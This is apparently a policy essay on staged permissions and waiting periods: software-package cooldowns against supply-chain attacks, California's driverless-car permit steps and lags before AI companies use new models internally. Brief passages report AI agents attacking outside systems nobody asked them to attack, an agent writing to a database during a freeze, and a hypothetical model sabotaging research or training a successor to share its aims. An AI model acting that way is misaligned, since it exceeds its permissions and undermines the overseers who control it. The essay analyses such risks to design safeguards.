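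Even this assumes that someone notices every bad correction. If reviewers catch only 39 per cent of them, the share of hidden faults that participants caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 500 apparently clean corrections are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5 per cent. A threshold based on approvals is even weaker, because an agent whose supervisor has stopped reading will very quickly reach a 97 per cent approval rate. The company would then remove the supervisor on the basis of approvals given without review.

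The count also gives every error the same weight, though deleting a table is far more serious than misspelling a street name. It may no longer apply after the company replaces the model inside the agent, since the new model did not make those 500 corrections. A cautious company would then move the agent down a step and let it regain that step, perhaps faster than before.

### What change approval boards achieved

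Some software firms have long required a similar review for every change to a live system. A change approval board, usually made up of people outside the team that wrote the change, approves or rejects it. The research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google, asked about these boards in its yearly surveys of people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports the results, based on about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations.

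Respondents said whether an outside body had to approve all of their changes, only high-risk ones, or none, and whether colleagues reviewed the changes instead. They also estimated how often their team released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from failures, and what share of its changes failed. Teams that needed outside approval for every change released less often, took longer to get changes to users, and recovered more slowly, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was unrelated to performance. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

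These are correlations, and several things could distort them. A firm may create a board after a bad outage, so boards may be more common where systems are already fragile. A board that prevented some failures in such a firm could then appear to have no effect. The respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and DORA recruited them partly by asking people to pass the survey on, so they do not represent all software firms. A survey of everyday failures is also weak evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason to review an agent's access to a database.

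The slower delivery is easier to believe, since waiting for a meeting takes time. A plausible explanation for the finding on failures is that a distant board knows too little to spot a fault in a change it reads about for five minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that better programmers caught more faults fits this explanation. This is a reason to prefer review by the database administrator over review by a committee, and to have peers review ordinary requests, with closer scrutiny for the few that could destroy data.

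### Access that nobody requested

A permission review covers only the expansions that someone requests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Nobody had requested that connection, so reviewers had no chance to refuse it. Approval prompts might not have helped either, because a supervisor who believed the targets were simulated would have had good reason to approve an attack on them.

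Catching this kind of expansion requires comparing what an agent can reach with what someone has approved. Before each test, a script could try to contact an outside server from inside the test environment, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. A company could check the database agent similarly by listing its login's rights every night and removing any without an approved request. That would also catch rights left over from old trials and rights the agent gained by accident when an administrator expanded a shared account's access for somebody else.

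## Holding back new software until faults come to light

A company can check an agent's access every night and still miss a fault that nobody has discovered yet. Programmers who rely on other people's code face this problem with every new release, so many now wait several days and install the release only if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

Most software includes packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with publishing rights to a package can release a new version worldwide within seconds. Attackers exploit this by stealing a maintainer's login and publishing a version that contains malware. In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages that together have more than 2 billion downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.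 The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours, long enough for automated update tools to pick them up.

A package cooldown is a rule against installing any release before it reaches a set age. A developer with a seven-day rule would have kept an older version of chalk that day, and npm removed the malicious one long before it would have been old enough to install. The wait works by giving other people time to examine the new version, whereas a waiting period for gun buyers depends on the buyer's wish fading. The developer will want the new version just as much a week later.

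### How quickly people find malicious releases

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten past attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious code was available for less than a week (Nesbitt, *package managers need to cool down*, 2026). He estimated that a 14-day wait would have stopped nine of the ten, according to a critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (2025).

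Most of the hijacked releases of 2026 disappeared even faster. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) lists five with well-documented timelines.

| Package | Date in 2026 | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| axios | 31 March | about 3 hours |
| lightning | 30 April | 42 minutes |
| TanStack (42 packages) | 11 May | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| keyv | 4 August | about 1 hour 40 minutes |
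| litellm | 21 October | 1 hour 43 minutes |

Even a one-day wait would have outlasted all five. Without one, even a fast response came too late to prevent every infection. The security firm Huntress saw the first axios infection 89 seconds after publication.

Waiting periods look less effective across a broader list of incidents. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* reviews 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Five of those eight were not malicious packages. Excluding them, the wait would have blocked 11 of 16.

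All of these lists leave out undiscovered attacks, which have no known exposure time and may last the longest. They also show only what a cooldown would have done. Nobody has yet compared infections in projects that use cooldowns with infections in similar projects that don't.

### From an option to a default

The tools that install packages adopted the idea quickly. pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, introduced a minimum release age in September 2025, on the grounds that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. Yarn followed the same month, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python tools and Ruby's Bundler now have the setting too. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's package manager is about to get it.

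Many of these tools impose a wait only if a developer turns it on. GitHub made the wait a default in Dependabot, a bot that proposes package updates to a project's developers. Since July 2026, Dependabot has held back ordinary updates until they are three days old unless a project opts out, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular projects before that change. Over ten months, 135 of them turned on the cooldown, and none dropped it entirely. Of the settings that specified a general delay, 64 per cent set it to seven days.

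That is weak evidence that seven days is right. Of the 75 projects that acted purely for security, 43 did so because an automated checker had flagged their settings, and Nesbitt notes that one such checker, zizmor, checks for a seven-day wait by default. Other companies have chosen very different periods. Snyk's update tool waits 21 days, while the code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours.

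Jurković's company applies a cooldown by routing package downloads through a gate that blocks npm and PyPI releases less than seven days old. In the first twelve days the gate blocked 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were all ordinary releases of well-known tools. This is one company's brief experience, but it illustrates that a cooldown mostly holds back harmless software, so the number of blocked downloads is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevented.

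### Attacks that got past a cooldown

In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for software teams, installed packages for an outside project whose settings included a seven-day cooldown. The project used a version of pnpm older than the cooldown feature. Hsu explains in *Postmortem* that this version ignored the setting without a warning and installed a malicious TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub credentials.

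A week later the attacker, posing as the contributor, published a malicious version of the Nx Console extension for VS Code. It was available for less than 40 minutes, but Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. The next day, GitHub disclosed that someone had copied about 3,800 of its internal code repositories through a malicious VS Code extension. GitHub did not name the extension, but StepSecurity (2026) reports that Nx was working with GitHub on the consequences of the Nx Console release.

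Nobody had checked that the cooldown was working. Replit's code freeze had a similar fault, because its agent could still write to the database. According to *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), the latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise. A company can also test its own rule by requesting a release published that morning and checking that the request fails.

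Even a working cooldown does not stop an attacker who waits longer than it lasts. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* describes how a buyer acquired more than 30 website plugins and planted a backdoor across them, starting in August 2025. The buyer left the backdoor dormant for eight months and activated it in April 2026, long after a seven-day wait would have ended.

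### Calculating the best wait

The right length depends on how quickly people find faults and how much the delay costs. Suppose a release has a chance *p* of containing a serious fault, which does harm *H* if a company installs the release before anyone finds it. Each day of waiting costs *c*. People find faults at a rate *r* per day, so a fault is still hidden after *T* days with probability e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. The expected total cost is

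*cT* + *pH*e<sup>−*rT*</sup>

One more day of waiting costs *c* and saves about *prH*e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. The savings shrink as time passes, and the company should stop waiting when they have fallen to *c*. Solving for *T* gives the best wait:

*T* = (1/*r*) ln(*prH*/*c*)

If *prH* is below *c*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

This example uses invented numbers for a new version of the software that runs the customer-database agent. People find half of all faults within two days, so *r* is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347. The chance of a serious fault is 1 per cent, the harm from one is $1,000,000, and each day of delay costs $200. Then *prH* is about $3,470, and the best wait is ln(17.3)/0.347, or about eight days.

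Waiting eight days lowers the expected cost from $10,000 to about $2,200. Waiting three days lowers it to about $4,100, which achieves three-quarters of the possible saving, and waiting 14 days lowers it to about $2,900. A company therefore loses little by waiting seven or ten days instead of eight, and how quickly faults are discovered matters far more.

| Time in which people find half of all faults | Best wait | Expected cost at the best wait |
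|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.5 days | $370 |
| 2 days | 8 days | $2,200 |
| 20 days | 16 days | $8,900 |
| 60 days | none | $10,000 |
| Never, because nobody is looking | none | $10,000 |

If nobody is looking for faults, *r* is zero and the expected cost is *cT* + *pH*. Waiting then adds the cost of delay without reducing the risk. The best wait is therefore zero, but the release still isn't safe, because the expected loss is $10,000. The company needs a different remedy, such as narrower access to reduce *H*, or someone to search for faults. On these figures, a tester who cut the time to find half of all faults from 20 days to two would be worth up to $6,700 for this release.

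The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which was not true in the WordPress case. If half the faults stay hidden for months, the best wait falls only slightly, to about six days, but the expected cost is about $6,800. A company could therefore choose the best wait and still bear most of the risk.

### What happens if everybody waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. If everyone used a cooldown, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm. The rate of discovery can be split into two parts to show when this matters:

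*r* = *a* + *bx*

Here *x* is the share of users who install a release at once, *bx* is the rate at which their use reveals faults, and *a* is the rate at which people and scanners find faults without using the software. If everyone waits, *x* is zero and faults are found only at rate *a*.

For crude malware, *a* seems to be high. Scanners and security researchers read new releases as soon as they appear, whether or not anyone else installs them. According to Appwrite, the security company Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes. Socket sells that scanner and so has an interest in the figure, but heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that an outside researcher found the packages after 20 minutes. An Nx Console maintainer received a routine email about a release they had not expected.

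People find other faults only once the software is in use. In 2024, someone noticed that a system was running slowly and then discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The compromised version had been available for about five weeks.

In the example, the best wait depends on how much of the discovery rate comes from scanners and researchers. If they account for two-thirds of it and everyone waits, finding half of the faults takes three days instead of two, and the best wait rises from about eight days to eleven. If they account for only a tenth, finding half of the faults takes 20 days, and the best wait is 16 days but removes little of the expected cost.

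Attackers may also change their methods. *on dependency cooldowns* points out that the exposure times come from a period when most targets updated quickly, so they cannot show what attackers would do if most targets waited. An attacker could program the malware to start after two weeks, but scanners would then have two weeks to read the code. An attacker using a stolen login would also risk the real maintainer noticing a release they hadn't made, though an attacker who had bought the package would not.

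*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes moving the wait from the user to the registry. Under this "upload queue", only volunteers who had agreed to test a new release could install it for the first several days. The Linux distribution Debian already makes most packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect developers who have never heard of cooldowns or whose tools ignore them. But the registry would have to decide which releases could skip the queue, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

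### Fixes that should not wait

Some releases fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the packages that AI coding agents install, warns that outdated packages expose a project to known and exploited flaws.

The formula covers this case through *c*. Suppose an unrepaired security hole in the database agent's software costs an expected $5,000 a day. That exceeds the $3,470 saved by the first day of waiting, so the company should install the fix at once. Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the version in use has a published security warning.

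Attackers could exploit any exception to the waiting period. An attacker who controls a package could report a vulnerability in an old version so that users rush to install the malicious new one, as *on dependency cooldowns* observes. To prevent this, a company could require someone other than the package's publisher to confirm that the vulnerability exists.

A single release may both repair a data leak and give an agent a new tool. Developers should separate the two where possible, so that they can ship the repair right away and delay the new tool.

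### Releasing to a few users first

Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* argues for sharing the risk of going first. In a phased rollout, developers release a change to a small share of users, then extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. This keeps *x* small without reducing it to zero.

Large software companies already release their own changes in stages. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes how Vercel releases a change to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere. In one year, Stripe automatically reversed 1,100 of its 5,978 releases because they failed checks, though it has not said how many of those were false alarms.

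A small first group usually catches common faults but misses rare ones. Suppose a service has 100,000 users and releases a change to 5,000 of them. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, the chance that at least one person in the group encounters it is over 99 per cent. If it affects one user in 100,000, the chance is about 5 per cent.

Someone also has to notice the fault before the stage ends. In early 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, at least one of which had passed several weeks of internal testing. It promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the system less capable. paddo doubts that a six-hour trial with 5 per cent of users would reveal a problem that appears only in complaints three weeks later. For changes like these, each stage would have to last as long as complaints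 take to arrive.

### The backlog after a freeze

After a serious outage, companies often pause all software releases. *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk by Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix, argues against such blanket freezes. A freeze delays security patches too, and the accumulated changes all go live together when it ends.

If a company that normally makes ten changes a day holds them back for two weeks, 140 changes go live on the first day afterwards. If the system then fails, engineers have 140 changes to check instead of ten, and 9,730 pairs of changes that might have interfered with each other instead of 45.

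A package cooldown avoids this because each release's waiting period starts when it is published. If ten releases a day enter a one-week cooldown, ten a day leave it a week later. Requests for AI agent permissions can be staggered in the same way. If a company instead blocks all requests until the end of the quarter, it will have to monitor dozens of new permissions taking effect in one morning. Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with controls that depend on how important a service is and how far a failure could spread, so that low-risk changes can continue.

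### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists' arguments about how fast society should adopt AI differ in a way close to the split between *a* and *bx*. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption relies on learning over time, while Gans's case for faster adoption relies on learning from use. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Gans's case for speed is stronger if society can reverse adoption.

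If people discover faults through use, there is a case for releasing a system quickly. Suppose *x* is now the share of possible users who have the system, a fault does damage at a rate of *hx* per day, and use reveals the fault at a rate of *bx* per day. On average, people find the fault after 1/(*bx*) days. The expected damage by then is *hx* × 1/(*bx*), or *h*/*b*, whatever the value of *x*. Releasing the system to only a tenth of the users slows both the damage and the discovery tenfold, so the expected total stays the same while everyone else goes without the system.

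This result assumes that people stop the damage as soon as they find the fault. If they need *L* days to respond, the system does a further *hxL* of damage, which does grow with the number of users. That favours a small start when a repair takes weeks, or when the company cannot withdraw the system because customers depend on it. The calculation also assumes that damage builds up gradually, which is not true if an agent suddenly deletes a database. Even then, a company that has given the agent only a twentieth of its records will lose only those.

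The evidence from packages applies much better to some AI expansions than to others. Everyone who installs axios gets the same code, so when a stranger in Melbourne finds a fault, a company in Leeds that has not yet installed that version can avoid it. The same is true of a new version of a widely used model, or a tool that thousands of agents share, so a company may learn something just by waiting a week. Even then, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a tool can later fetch code that did not exist when someone reviewed the tool.

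Write access to one company's customer database is different because no outsider is testing the agent on those tables. For that permission, *r* depends entirely on the company's own staff, and it is zero in any week when nobody runs the agent on a copy of the database or reads its proposed edits.

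## Stepwise permits for driverless cars

Like the team with the customer database, a company with a driverless car has to find most of its software's faults itself, because hardly anyone outside the company can test it. California makes these companies test in stages, starting with a safety driver in the car and ending with paying passengers and nobody at the wheel. Each stage produces a record that officials can examine before they allow the next.

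Regulators have probably been widening permission step by step for longer with driverless cars than with any other use of AI. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules for testing with a safety driver in 2014 and added rules for cars without one in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

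### Two agencies and four steps

The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides.

| Step | Agency | Main evidence for an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained test drivers with good driving records |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
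| Deployment, meaning public use | DMV | 50,000 more miles without a driver, and no "unreasonable risk" |
| Paid driverless rides | CPUC | The DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument that the car's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may consult outside experts about it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

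The mileage minimums date only from April 2026. The 2018 rules did not require a company to drive any set distance before applying for the next permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announced a minimum of 500,000 miles per stage for self-driving heavy trucks, which the state had previously banned. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that in August the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

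The minimums determine when a company may apply, but meeting them proves little about safety. Under the 3/*n* rule used earlier for an agent's clean corrections, a car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate of about one crash every 17,000 miles. Someone who drove 13,000 miles a year at that rate would crash about every 15 months. Officials must therefore rely on the safety case and their own judgement, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk".

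### Asking for new areas, hours or speeds

A deployment permit covers only certain places, hours, speeds, types of road and weather, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. To serve a new area, a company needs the DMV's approval and then sends the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan. The commissioners vote on a company's first application for paid driverless service, but their staff decide most later changes.

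Anyone may protest to the CPUC within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as a material error in the company's data or a breach of the commission's rules. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) shows how narrow these grounds are. In early 2026, San Diego's public transport agency protested against a plan by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to expand there. The agency feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that left Waymo cars standing in the streets. CPUC staff answered that safe driving was a matter for the DMV.

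But the DMV, which had the power to act on the transit agency's main safety concern, had approved the new area on 21 November, a month before the power cut. The agency had 20 days to send objections to other officials, who could not act on that concern. The DMV can restrict a permit later, but by then the cars may be on the road.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

San Francisco officials had raised similar concerns three years earlier. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to offer paid rides throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or stopped in traffic, sometimes for hours. On 10 August the commission approved paid driverless service by Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned.

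Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise showed officials a video of the crash but allegedly paused it before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and the company never regained them. In late 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service.

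The earlier steps had already shown that the cars could stall. The commission knew of the complaints and approved the expansion anyway, so more testing would have helped with that problem only if it changed the decision. More driving might not have revealed the dragging problem, because a car may drive millions of miles before another vehicle throws someone under it. Engineers could have staged such a crash with a dummy if they had thought of the possibility.

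Testing also cannot protect the public from a company that conceals what happened. California's 2018 rules made such concealment harder to detect, because they required companies to send the DMV crash reports during testing but not once they had a deployment permit. In practice the DMV still received crash data, and federal rules also required companies to report crashes. Since April 2026 the state has required crash reports at every stage.

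The steps worked better for Pony.ai, another developer. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error shut down the driving system. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, Pony.ai corrected the code, and the DMV later let it test again with a safety driver. The fault appeared in ordinary driving, before the company was selling rides to the public.

### What Waymo's waits changed

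Waymo has asked the CPUC for permission four times. Huneycutt gives the dates.

| Area requested | Sent to the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
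| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In February 2024 CPUC staff suspended the second request for up to 120 days to review it further, then approved it on 1 March. Several protesters asked the commissioners to reconsider, but the commissioners upheld the approval in June. The suspension seems to have delayed the expansion slightly and changed nothing else about it.

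The fourth request took far longer. In May 2026 staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its procedures, and staff approved the expansion as requested. The decision mentions no change that Waymo made in response, though preparing the answers may have led the company to examine those procedures more closely.

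The delay probably set back Waymo's service by less than 198 days, because much of the review overlapped with preparations that Waymo had to make anyway. The company took 68 days after the DMV's approval to write to the CPUC, and it did not plan to welcome its first San Diego riders until mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that, even after the final approval, Waymo said it would not launch in all the new areas at once.

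The wait may still have helped San Diego, because Waymo's cars kept driving elsewhere. During the San Francisco power cut, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on the phone to get cars moved. Waymo then updated its software to handle dark traffic signals better. San Diego could start with the updated cars, and could also benefit from a new state rule that requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

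The power cut exposed a problem that depends on the size of the fleet. One stopped car is a nuisance, but hundreds that stop for the same reason can block a city's streets and overwhelm call centre staff. A company can test each car for 50,000 miles without learning how well its call centre handles requests from all of them at once.

### Years of freeway driving, then a ban

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025, by which time it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month there. It opened freeway rides to the public that November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) says Waymo had been driving on the state's freeways for years before then, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported millions of miles of freeway testing with employees and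 guests.

Despite that record, Waymo cars were involved in 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo paused freeway rides, filed a recall to change the software, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November.

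The ban was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Since April the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, location or speed without withdrawing its whole permit. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, but on freeways it has gone back to an earlier step, testing with a specialist in the car. Officials may act sooner when they can deal with one fault without shutting down an entire service.

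Parties at the CPUC disagree about how much a company's existing record should count when it expands. Companies new to the CPUC's programmes must attest to 30 days of driving on California roads. Los Angeles's transport department wanted a new attestation for some expansions, such as a first move onto freeways. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi developer, opposed this. In *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal to the other commissioners, Baker (2026) sided with the companies because their cars already had on-road experience.

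The November incidents weaken that argument, since a company does not learn how its cars handle a freeway closure by driving them on city streets for years. But another 30 days would hardly have helped Waymo, which had driven on freeways for years and had already tried to fix this fault.

### A state with fewer steps

Arizona relies mostly on a company's written statements that its cars comply with the law and does not require a series of permits. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona in driverless trucking.

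Federal reports since 2021 list 1,352 crashes involving automated vehicles in California and 435 in Arizona, but these totals cannot show which state's rules are safer without the number of miles driven. The roadworks incidents are more informative because they happened in both Phoenix and the Bay Area, so California's extra steps had not kept the fault off its roads. However, California did force a stop, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, which gave riders and road workers in Arizona some protection even though California's regulator has no authority there.

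### Does delay cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each month of delay leaves people at greater risk. Mothers Against Drunk Driving was among the 29 organisations and individuals that supported Waymo's fourth request, many of which argued that expansion would reduce crashes. Potter reports that Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

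The number of injury crashes that a delay fails to prevent is roughly

*m* × *T* × *h* × *e*

where *m* is the number of miles a month that driverless cars would take over from human drivers, *T* is the delay in months, *h* is the human rate of injury crashes per mile and *e* is the share of them that driverless cars avoid. Suppose that Waymo's fourth expansion would have replaced 2 million miles a month, and that people have one injury crash per million miles. If *e* is 0.82, a delay of six and a half months costs about 11 injury crashes. If Waymo's figure is twice too high, the cost is still about five.

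But *m* includes only trips that replace human driving, and a passenger who would otherwise have taken the trolley may be no safer in a robotaxi. Waymo, which benefits from the expansion, supplies the value of *e*, and that value depends on which human drivers and roads the company uses for comparison. It is also an average over past trips, so it is weak evidence about a new kind of road.

Deaths are even harder to measure. About 40,000 Americans die in crashes each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is one death per 80 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than this. Waymo drove far less than that in California, 61.5 million miles, and changed its software along the way.

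Delay would do far more harm if it held back the growth of driverless cars as a whole. If they would eventually prevent half of American road deaths, reaching that point six months later would mean about 10,000 more deaths. A local review that overlaps with a company's preparations is unlikely to cause such a delay. A scandal could slow the industry more than a review would, since Cruise's robotaxis never returned after theirs, so proponents of driverless cars also have a reason to want faults found while fleets are small.

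### Waiting for a date or for a track record

Unlike a fixed waiting period, a mileage requirement delays small fleets longer than large ones. One car that drives 200 miles a day needs about eight months to cover 50,000 miles. At its average pace between 2023 and September 2025, Waymo's California fleet covered that distance in less than a day. The 50,000-mile minimum therefore slows a start-up but barely slows a company with thousands of cars, even though the larger fleet exposes more people to a fault.

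Miles are better evidence than days only if they include the situations in which the car might fail. If a car comes across a closed freeway work zone once every 100,000 miles on average, it has only about a 39 per cent chance of meeting at least one in 50,000 miles. Regulators could count work zones instead of miles, and require a car to pass 300 in a row without entering the closed area, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that it enters fewer than one in 100. A company could stage many of these on a closed course, and would need to repeat at least some after changing the software.

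The DMV's conditions for ending the freeway ban are closer to such a test than its mileage minimums are. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban does not expire automatically, so the cars stay off the freeways unless Waymo provides this evidence. The DMV has not said publicly how many work zones a car must pass, which leaves Waymo without a clear target and makes it hard for others to judge whether the eventual decision is sound.

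## Waiting periods before AI companies use a new model for their own research

When an AI company finishes training a model, its engineers can start using it at once, before any customer has access. This is called internal deployment, and one form of it is using the model to help build later models. In 2026, several people proposed slowing this form with a deployment lag, a waiting period between training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and using it to help build its successors.

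The waiting period is meant to slow what researchers call recursive self-improvement. Engineers use the newest model to write code, filter training data and run the company's chips more efficiently. The next model therefore arrives sooner, and engineers use it to speed up work on the one after that. In the fullest form of this process, which does not exist yet, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same.

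CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at Anthropic produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80 per cent of the company's code. Progress has sped up much less. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This gap is unsurprising because researchers also need chips for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. If AI's help nearly doubles the pace, banning it altogether would cut the pace by about half. A waiting period would block only the newest models, so today it would slow progress by less than that.

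### Sixty to 90 days for everyone, 14 for Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

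Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a possible US law with five principles, one of which is a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for minor research chores for years, so a law needs some principled way to separate those chores from a model building its own successor. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length in a hostile reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

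Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow. Because the restriction covers only capabilities research, safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, which gives them a two-week head start.

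The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to this kind of work, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number does not measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company was using the time for security work.

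Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. By contrast, engineers may use the model once the 14-day wait is over, unless somebody decides otherwise.

In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had suggested a much longer lag, letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed this as one of four options, along with a temporary halt, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety work, and a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors. They argued that a lag, besides slowing the loop, would postpone the day when a sufficiently capable model with aims of its own might sabotage research or train its successor to share those aims.

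### From fingerprint to first use

None of these proposals gives much detail about how to run a lag, but *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) gives more.

Under Wang's design, a company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Before using one, it sends an auditor a hash, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the company cannot file one model and later use another under the same entry. The auditor can record the hash without holding the weights.

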